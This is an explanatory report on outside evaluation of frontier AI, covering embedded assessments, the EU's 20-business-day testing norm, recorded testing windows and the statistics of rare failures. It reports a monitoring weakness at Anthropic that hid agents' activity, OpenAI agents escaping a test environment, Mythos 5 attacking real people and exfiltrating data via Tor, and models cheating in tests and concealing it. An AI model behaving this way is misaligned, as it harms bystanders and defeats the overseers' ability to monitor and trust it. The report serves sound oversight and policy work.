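In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, usually in the developer's own offices. Most of the team work at GovAI, which researches AI governance. Their main argument is that the danger from a model depends partly on what the company lets it do internally, which tools and permissions it has, and who is watching, and that testers who connect to the model from outside see none of this.

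If a developer built a copy of its systems for remote testers, the copy would soon be out of date, because engineers are always adding tools, adjusting permissions and updating models in the real systems. Testers would also have no good way to check how closely the copy matched the original.

Working on site can also be safer for the company. A remote tester needs login details that a thief could steal, especially for access to a model's inner workings. In the developer's offices, the tester can use a company computer under supervision and leave all sensitive material there. This is one way to resolve the deadlock between security and access that Hurel and colleagues described.

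Evaluators already working inside the company can also respond faster to new questions. They can ask an engineer how a dataset was built, request missing records and test a fix on the real system. If an incident happens, they already know the systems and have the necessary contracts.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to cover at least how well the company monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions restrict them, and how well aligned the models are. They recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. If a developer can't arrange that yet, evaluators should visit at regular intervals and return after any serious incident. A senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, the worst cases should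 also go to a government agency.

None of this would depend on a launch date. The assessors would follow the company's work from one model to the next, like bank examiners or the inspectors at a nuclear plant. METR had already taken a step in this direction with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whole companies instead of single models. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of releases.

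### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR said this would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

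METR also had three weeks for its work on GPT-5, but in that case it examined a model. At Anthropic it found faults in the company's controls. These could have affected any model working under those controls, so repairing them can help with future models too. The Anthropic assessment was small and covered only some of the monitoring, so it gives little idea of how many other weaknesses remained.

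The second assessment took place after the Hugging Face attack. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining what its agents had done in the attack. They could ask staff how the company had assembled its data and request a fuller set of records, but they could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. Even with better access, six days was also a short window for so much material, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

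### Commitments and the agreements of November

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered essential for verifying that developers follow their publicly stated safety practices. Anthropic committed to an ongoing arrangement, which is closer to what Charnock and colleagues recommend than a single visit would be. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

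OpenAI announced its first agreements in mid-November, the same week California sued the company. Two of the four assessors, Transluce and Goodfire, had not done this kind of work on OpenAI's releases before. Transluce is a research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside models.

| Assessor | Access or setting | Task |
|---|---|---|
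| Apollo Research | Selected models, some unreleased; training data; records of flagged behaviour and of interventions | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would detect it |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments, covering alignment and monitoring |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations after training | Find gaps and suggest improvements |
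| Goodfire | Work at OpenAI on models during training | Help find faults and study alignment |

Reinforcement learning, the subject of METR's work, is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Depending on their task, assessors can also see source code, technical documents and several versions of a model, and talk to the researchers responsible. This is a large change for Apollo, which previously had three days with one nearly final checkpoint. Apollo can now look at what OpenAI trained the model on and at cases where the company had to intervene. This evidence doesn't depend on whether the model behaves well in a test.

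The four tasks ITPro describes under the agreements all concern alignment or monitoring. None is mainly about the security controls and permissions that Charnock and colleagues put on their minimum list. Those controls failed when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July. OpenAI calls this work a first phase and plans more embedded work, so it may add security controls and permissions later.

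ITPro reads the announcement as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that the assessments also support its commitments under the September White House accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic before the accord but after the Hugging Face attack became public, so pressure probably played some part. The four assessors had not yet reported when OpenAI announced the agreements.

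### Independence

The company chooses the assessors who work inside it, and they depend on it for access. Long collaboration can further weaken their independence, since people may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues they see every day. Assessment can also easily mix with assistance, as Goodfire's role shows. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it finds. Such work may make the models safer, but it gives the public weaker evidence than an assessment written for outsiders.

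Control over publication matters even more. OpenAI had a legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the final say over their reports. Developers could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions.

They also mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before publication. That might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would make the published reports misleading as a group. Suppose assessors carry out ten assessments and find serious problems in four. If the developers withdraw from three of those four, the public sees seven reports, of which only one describes a serious problem, so the apparent rate is 14% instead of 40%. If companies had to announce every assessment at the start, readers would at least know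 that reports were missing.

Rules from banking could help with personal conflicts of interest. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from an institution they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods mainly to stop assessors from taking secrets to a competitor. A ban on joining the assessed company would also remove a reason to assess it leniently.

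### Confidentiality and cost

Developers worry that assessors will learn more than they need to. An assessor in the building may overhear a conversation about an unreleased product or notice how engineers solve a problem, and no contract can make them forget it. Companies can keep assessors away from unrelated teams, log what they open and check their notes before they leave. But assessors confined to one room with a prepared set of documents miss the chance encounters and informal conversations that are part of the reason for having them there.

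Inviting assessors also carries legal risks. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered it to hand over a report by its security consultant. An AI company's opponents might obtain an assessor's findings in the same way, as California or another plaintiff could try to do with OpenAI. A developer could therefore create evidence against itself by inviting assessors, which it would avoid by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will largely have to bear this risk, because an assessment that could never reveal wrongdoing would be worthless. A legal duty to admit assessors would at least expose every developer to the same risk. An Illinois law of 2026, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, although the audit covers compliance with the law and not everything an embedded assessor might examine.

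The developer's staff also have to spend time checking assessors' backgrounds, providing equipment, supervising the assessors and answering their questions. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to far outweigh this work. Much of the preparation resembles what companies already do for new employees, and preventing one serious incident could offset much of it. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

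The burden is probably heavier for the evaluators, because few organisations can do this work. METR used one person for its three weeks at Anthropic, and continuous assessment of several companies would need many more. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time, but acknowledge that evaluators may first have to move staff from research and pre-release testing. Apollo and METR could then have fewer people available the next time a developer wants a model tested in a few days.

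## The European norm of 20 business days and the windows on record

Embedded assessors can follow a company's work for months, but most outside testers still examine one model shortly before its launch. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a guide for developers of general-purpose AI dated 10 July 2025, states that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most serious risks and most testing methods. That is four weeks without holidays, and few outside testers on the public record have had that long.

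### What the Code asks for

Appendix 3.4 of the Code's chapter on safety and security gives 20 business days as an example. Developers commit to giving a team enough time to design or adapt its evaluations, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. A developer can therefore argue that a well-tried test needs less than 20 days, and an evaluator can argue that a new one needs more. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* overstates the rule when it says the Code "requires" 20 days for most evaluations.

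The appendix gives no reasons for the figure of 20 business days. Four weeks would be enough for the light and standard tiers of AISI's pilot scheme, but probably not for the elevated tier as well.

The 20 days cover the evaluators' work, including preparation and analysis, but not time for the developer to respond. A company could receive the findings on the twentieth day, release the model the next morning, and still have followed the example.

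Besides time, the Code asks that evaluators get enough computing power for long runs and repeats, enough staff, and engineers to find software faults that make a model look weaker than it is. Where appropriate, they should also get the version with the fewest safeguards. They have to match the elicitation skills of the people who might realistically misuse the model, and reduce the risk that the model deceives them. A team with six days, as METR had with o1-preview, could hardly do that for an unfamiliar model.

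### Whom the Code binds

The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", according to *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The EU's AI Act uses this term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Code requires every signatory to consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

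Signing the Code is voluntary. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. She writes that X, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety chapter, which contains the 20-business-day norm, and that Meta did not sign. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

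Signatories must hire independent outside evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, meaning one that was on the market before the Code or has completed the full risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference likely to make it materially more dangerous.

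Claude Opus 4.6 shows how hard it is for a frontier model to meet these conditions. It was no better than Opus 4.5 at fixing software, but much better at abstract reasoning and at recognizing tests, an ability the Code lists as a possible source of systemic risk. The comparison is separate for each risk, so Anthropic could perhaps have claimed the exception for one, but probably not for all four.

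The conditions also appear to prevent a model that skipped part of the full assessment from serving as the reference for the next one. This should keep small increases in risk from accumulating unnoticed through a series of exemptions.

The other exception is for a developer that looks early for qualified evaluators and fails to find any. The Code suggests keeping a public call open for 20 business days, the same period as for the tests. A developer that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In mid-2026 it was still unclear who counts as qualified. In its *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on how independent and experienced outside evaluators should be. Until the Commission settles this, a developer has some room to say that nobody suitable was available.

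### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

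A signatory that gives testers three days now has to be able to explain why to a regulator, but the 20 days are not a legal minimum. The Commission would have to show that a company had broken the Act, and a company that gave its testers 15 days could argue that this was enough for the risk and the method.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests dealt with the safety and security of models, including independent outside evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

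If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the provider must then grant access and risks a fine if it refuses. An implementing regulation with the details entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a draft provision that would give the Commission access to the model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on, along with every level of access that the provider's employees have. If the final text kept this provision, European officials could examine models more closely than almost any outside tester has so far.

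It is unclear how strictly the Commission will use these powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Trump administration has attacked the EU's digital rules, and nearly all the companies concerned are American. By early December there was no public decision on whether a developer had given outside testers enough time.

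### A standard from the evaluators

Evaluators have also arrived at 20 business days. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of independent evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. METR's staff helped to write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). miclchen quotes the standard: "At least 20 business days are often necessary" to carry out the stages of an evaluation when the system is substantially new.

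That claim is narrower than the European one, since it concerns substantially new systems and is qualified by "often", while the Code's claim covers most risks and methods. The agreement between the two is weak evidence that 20 business days is the right number, because one group of drafters may have taken it from the other, or both from the same experts. Evaluators also have an interest in asking for more time, though they know best how long their work takes.

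### Three levels of access

Neither text explains in detail what access testers should have during the 20 days. Jacob Charnock, who later led the proposal for embedded assessments, and four colleagues tried to fill this gap in January 2026. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* they proposed three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
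|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, including the model's reasoning, checkpoints and versions without safety training | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning and the probabilities behind the model's choice of words | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant gains in capability |
| AL3 | Also full access to the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Very large gains, or releases that depend on the results |

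Even the lowest level, AL1, provides more than many testers have had. Apollo received early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, as AL1 provides, but at most 12 days before the release. Charnock and his colleagues still thought the big developers could clearly provide AL2. They thought it was unlikely to create significant security risks, and expected existing technical and legal safeguards to address most of the remaining risks.

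The description of AL1 is not quite consistent. The table gives testers at least 20 business days, but the text says they have too little time to repeat tests or design new ones. The Code's 20 days are meant to allow time for that work. A developer could use the text to justify a much shorter test and still call it AL1.

Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. Suppose a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A tester who sees only outputs and asks 100 times will estimate that rate with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A tester who can read the model's probabilities may get the figure from a single attempt. But reading probabilities helps little with a long hacking task, which a model can complete in countless ways. Extra information can even be useless in a short test because testers have no time to read it.

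### Documented windows, 2023 to 2026

The table below lists outside tests with a stated date or duration. Most rows come from miclchen's AI-drafted compilation of system cards and METR's reports, so they are less certain than rows taken directly from the developers' documents.

| Model | Tester | First access | Time for testing | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Outside experts | Not stated; recruitment began in August 2022 | Not stated | March 2023 | miclchen |
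| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Outside groups | Not stated | "A number of weeks" | February 2024 | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | Outside red-teamers | Early March 2024 | About 10 weeks before launch, then until late June | 13 May 2024 | miclchen |
| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | 6 days | 12 September 2024 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | Not stated | 7 days | February 2025 | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Not stated | Mostly one week | February 2025 | miclchen |
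| o3 | METR | Not stated | 15 days or three weeks | April 2025 | OpenAI; METR |
| ChatGPT agent | AISI | May 2025 | Four rounds over several weeks | 17 July 2025 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | Three weeks | 7 August 2025 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | 22 September 2025 | Less than a week | 29 September 2025 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | Two weeks | November 2025 | miclchen |
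| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 13 November 2025 | 8 days | 24 November 2025 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | Not stated | 3 working days | 5 February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | 24 January 2026 | Not stated | 5 February 2026 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Not stated; tests began on 2 April 2026 | 8 days | April 2026 | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | Not stated | 3 days | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI |

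Among the capability evaluations, METR's work on GPT-5 comes closest to the European norm. There were exactly 20 business days from 10 July to the day before the release, but it is unclear whether METR kept its access to the end. It gave OpenAI preliminary results on the 17th. Charnock and colleagues wrote that no developer appeared to have allowed outside evaluators more than 20 business days. AISI's work on ChatGPT agent is an exception. It lasted at least seven weeks before the release, though AISI tested a series of prototypes rather than a single finished model.

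*Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, records companies' answers to a question about their longest outside tests. OpenAI reported more than two weeks of continuous access for o3, which fits both METR's 15 days and its three weeks. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI claimed more than three weeks, but this may describe a plan, because it also wrote that it "intends" to share its model with outside organisations, which it would not name. xAI had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous capabilities before release.

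### Models tested after release

Google reportedly gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March 2025. Google called that first public version experimental and published a model card some weeks later. It has said that it kept its public safety commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, examined the model.

Both accounts can be true. Other testers may have had the model before March, or Google may have counted the later, general launch as the real release. *Expanding External Access* cites Google's model card as an example of outside evaluations informing a risk assessment before deployment. But anyone could use the experimental version, so a dangerous ability would have reached the public before AISI could test for it. A rule about testing before release has little effect if a developer can call a public version experimental and start testing then.

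Outsiders also often test open-weight models only after release, as CAISI did with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. They can study the model's internals, fine-tune it and test it for as long as they like without asking the developer, advantages that METR and Apollo rarely get. Their findings come too late to change that release, but testers can use them to warn governments and guide the next one.

### Have the windows shrunk?

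The table lists months of testing for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and three days for GPT-6 Astra, but these figures describe different kinds of testing and cannot be compared directly. OpenAI said in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red-teamers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, had worked with various versions of GPT-4o for several months. That same spring, the company's own staff had one week to formally test the model for catastrophic risks.

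METR's windows with OpenAI's models allow a fairer comparison because the tester and developer stay the same. METR had six days with o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, at least 15 with o3 and three weeks with GPT-5. Its time more than tripled in under a year. Part of that increase came during the months in which the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing to days. The window then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR regarded as a small step beyond GPT-5. METR did not report its time with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unknown whether the fall continued.

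AISI seems to have had less time with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, though the two published figures may not cover the same tests.

The published durations from 2026 are shorter overall than those from 2025. Apart from AISI's long work on ChatGPT agent, the 2025 tests lasted from less than a week to three weeks, with a median of about eight days. The three from 2026 lasted three working days, eight days and three days. Testing time may have shrunk, but three figures are too few to establish a trend, and two of them are for tests of alignment rather than capabilities.

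miclchen included only models with a published testing duration and warned that they might not be typical. For 2026, the missing models include Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the most capable of the year. A developer that gives testers plenty of time has good reason to publish the figure, so the unpublished windows may well be shorter on average. But AISI's access dates are often secret for reasons unrelated to the length of the window, so some of the unpublished windows could have been long.

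Outside capability evaluations were already short in 2024, became longer for some of OpenAI's models in 2025, and have rarely come near 20 business days. The evidence therefore doesn't show a collapse in testing time. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, but early access can still be brief. Even windows of constant length would have become less adequate, because safeguards now take longer to break and the tasks that test a model's limits take longer to run.

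### The cost of waiting four weeks

Developers have a good commercial reason to keep tests short. Models that reach the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, stay there for a median of about seven weeks. A four-week wait would equal about 57% of that time.

How much of its lead a developer really loses depends on what its rivals do. Suppose that company A has a model ready on day 0 and company B has a better one ready on day 49. Each can release at once or wait 28 days for outside tests:

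| Who waits | A releases | B releases | A's time at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 0 | Day 49 | 49 days |
| Only A | Day 28 | Day 49 | 21 days |
| Only B | Day 0 | Day 77 | 77 days |
| Both | Day 28 | Day 77 | 49 days |

A company that waits when its rival does not gives up more than half its lead, but if both wait, neither loses anything to the other. This is a strong argument for a common norm, since each company may be willing to wait only if its rivals do. The European Code partly provides one, because most of the leading American developers signed it. However, Meta did not sign, the Code does not reach developers that do not sell in Europe, and the words "for example" let a signatory in a hurry decide that its case is different.

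A shared wait still has drawbacks. Customers wait four more weeks for a better model, and so do people who would use it to find and repair security flaws. The developer also has to assign staff to supervise the testers and answer their questions. A month's delay does not make everyone safer if a comparable model that outsiders haven't tested is already on sale.

The developer can avoid much of the delay by giving testers a checkpoint before the model is finished. If testers start four weeks before the planned release, while the company runs its own tests, the launch date need not move. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have had to give Apollo access by 8 January instead of 24 January. But the model may change a great deal in those weeks, as Charnock and his colleagues also point out. OpenAI's hacking tests of o1-preview showed how far even a nearly final version can differ from the released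 one. Testers would therefore need a few days at the end to repeat their most important tests on the final model.

The US access period could come before the 20 business days or run at the same time. Twenty business days are 28 calendar days, almost the same as the US maximum of 30. If US agencies and outside evaluators test at the same time, a developer can satisfy both in about a month. If the evaluators have to wait for the agencies, as AISI apparently did in September 2026, the two periods together take 58 days, which is longer than a leading model typically stays at the top.

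OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 19 business days after its warning on 7 August. That interval was nearly as long as the European norm of 20 business days, but outside testers got little benefit from it, as Apollo tested the model for only three days. OpenAI may not have had a nearly final version for most of the 19 days, but it could have let Apollo start on an earlier one.

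## What testers can establish in days, weeks and months

How much testers can establish in a given time depends on the kind of claim. They may need only hours to show that a model can do something dangerous, because seeing it do so once is enough. It takes far longer to show that a model can't do something, or will almost never do it, and for some dangers no testing window on record would be long enough.

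### What a clean record is worth

A long series of safe answers only limits how common failures can be. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and that the runs are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the others. The chance of n runs without misbehaviour is (1 − p)^n. The chance that testers see the misbehaviour at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Testers can find common behaviour almost at once. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on outside targets in 29.2% of runs. At that rate, ten runs have a 97% chance of including at least one such attack. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, ten runs have a 0.1% chance of revealing it, and even 10,000 runs have a 37% chance of missing it.

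Testers who have seen no failures in n tests can use the same formula to work out how common failures might still be. They solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 to find the failure rate p that would have given them only a 5% chance of seeing none. For small p, the answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were higher, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing a failure.

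For example, suppose that a team completes 200 runs a day without a failure, and that after release users give the model a million similar tasks a day:

| Testing time | Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Daily failures still possible after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 20 days | 4,000 | 0.075% | 750 |
| 125 days (six months of working days) | 25,000 | 0.012% | 120 |

The real number of failures may be zero, but the team can't rule out any number up to the bound. A developer might accept 750 mislabelled pieces of data a day, but not 750 cyberattacks. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the team would need three million clean runs, which would take 60 years at its pace.

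Computing power can replace many of those days. Apollo completed 20,000 clean runs of one scenario during its three days with GPT-6 Astra, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%, a fifth of the bound after 20 days in the example. But that bound applies to ordinary use only if the runs were a fair sample of it, which is doubtful because Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test.

### Where the calculation breaks down

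The 3/n rule gives a valid bound on the average failure rate if testers draw their tasks at random from the same mix that users will give the model, and run each task once. The tasks do not all have to be equally risky. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one failure in n queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the failure rates of the individual queries.

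But testers often run a small number of scenarios many times. Suppose the 4,000 runs in the example consist of 20 scenarios with 200 runs each, and the model always misbehaves in some kinds of situation and never in others. Repeat runs of a scenario then add nothing, and the team has sampled only 20 situations. A clean record would be compatible with misbehaviour in up to 14% of situations, not 0.075%.

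Rewording a harmful request can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, generally without changing their meaning. They estimated that Phi-4, a small model, had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked one reworded version. A tester who asked the original question 10,000 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

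Evaluation awareness can distort every run in the same direction. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked it to tell tests from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Often the format showed that it was a test, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Repeating the tests can't correct for this distortion, which is why Apollo declined to assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

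The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If an automated grader catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. Nor does the bound apply to a determined attacker, who searches for a request that works instead of picking requests at random. The time skilled red-teamers need to break safeguards is therefore a better measure of those safeguards than the failure rate on typical requests.

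### What more computing can speed up

Testers can do some of their work faster by running more of it at once. The team in the example could fit its 20 days of runs into three by making about 1,330 runs a day, if it had the money and the developer raised its usage limit. Testers can also get through fixed sets of questions faster this way.

Testers can also skip runs they don't need. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool, optstop, for evaluators who face longer and more expensive tests with less time between releases. The tool repeats each question only until the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, reports that this method removed between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts in an evaluation with 200 questions and ten attempts at each.

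The savings come from questions whose results soon become clear. They are likely to be smaller when testers are looking for something rare, because testers would see the same short series of identical results whether or not the rare event was possible. To allow for this, the method is more conservative with weak models, for which an occasional success matters most.

Long agent tasks are harder to fit into a short testing window, and testers who stop them early to save time will underestimate the model's capabilities, as AISI found in its hacking tests.

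More computing power also can't shorten the work that people do between runs. Suppose a 20-day evaluation consists of 12 days of computer runs and eight days of human work that can't overlap with them. Ten times the computing power would reduce the total to 9.2 days, and no amount could reduce it below eight.

### Work that needs people

Much of that human work goes into designing tests. Someone has to think of a way the model could cause harm, build a safe imitation of it and check that the imitation is realistic. If the concern is that an amateur could use the model to cause harm, for example, the AI Security Institute suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between amateurs and AI systems. Testers can do most of this before they get a new model, but their preparations may be useless if the model has new abilities or behaves in new ways.

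Elicitation is slow because each attempt depends on the last. Testers also need two separate sets of tasks, one for adjusting prompts and one for the final score. A team that uses the same tasks for both will overestimate the model, so AISI keeps them separate.

Testers also have to wait for repairs before they can retest. Ten teams working at once could have found more flaws in ChatGPT agent than AISI did alone, but they could not have combined AISI's four rounds of testing into one.

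Explaining why a model misbehaved takes even longer. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, an anonymity network. During a routine hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to carry out a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. AISI published its explanation 12 weeks later, on 23 October, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). Some of that time may have gone into writing and review, but the researchers also had to build simulated copies of the original test and run experiments in them.

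Researchers found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a belief that nothing was at stake can't fully explain those attacks. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

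### Checking for cheating

Success on a task proves a model's ability only if the model did the task without cheating. Cheating therefore weakens claims that a model can do something, the one kind of claim that testers can otherwise establish quickly.

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had examined for this behaviour sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. The models were allowed to attack a simulated target, and AISI counted it as cheating when they went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. Without being prompted to cheat, some models searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked the computer they were running on or probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer.

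Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. The figures are lower limits because the AI model that AISI used to search the records may have missed some cases.

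In one case, AISI set up a task incorrectly, and no model could solve it. The model being tested kept looking for a way around the problem. Eventually it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against a less secure system. Setup errors like this are more likely when a team has to prepare its tests in a hurry.

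Testers have no reliable shortcut for detecting cheating. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Reasoning traces are still worth reading, as METR learned a lot from GPT-5's, but the absence of any mention of cheating does not show that a model didn't cheat.

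AISI therefore has people read records by hand before it publishes a capability result. As far as it knows, none of its published figures includes a successful cheat, but it can't rule out one that nobody noticed. The checks delay results, and AISI warns that they could become difficult to carry out under pressure to keep up with faster releases.

If a person needs 15 minutes to check one run, the 4,000 runs in the earlier example would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days. Checking only the 10% that a monitor flagged as most suspicious would take about 12 days, but could miss problems in runs that did not look suspicious. A team that buys more computing power without hiring more people to check the results may therefore finish its runs sooner but still be delayed by the checking.

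### An eight-week trial in biology

Human uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with or without a model's help, can take months. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial so far in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The others had only the ordinary internet.

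The participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They got safety training but no instruction in laboratory technique, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. To pass one task, they had to keep human cells alive and growing through three transfers to fresh containers. More computing power could not have shortened this task, because its length depended on how fast the cells grew.

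Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate, the trial would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had.

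Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues combined the evidence, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for these models and novices, but there may have been a moderate effect or none.

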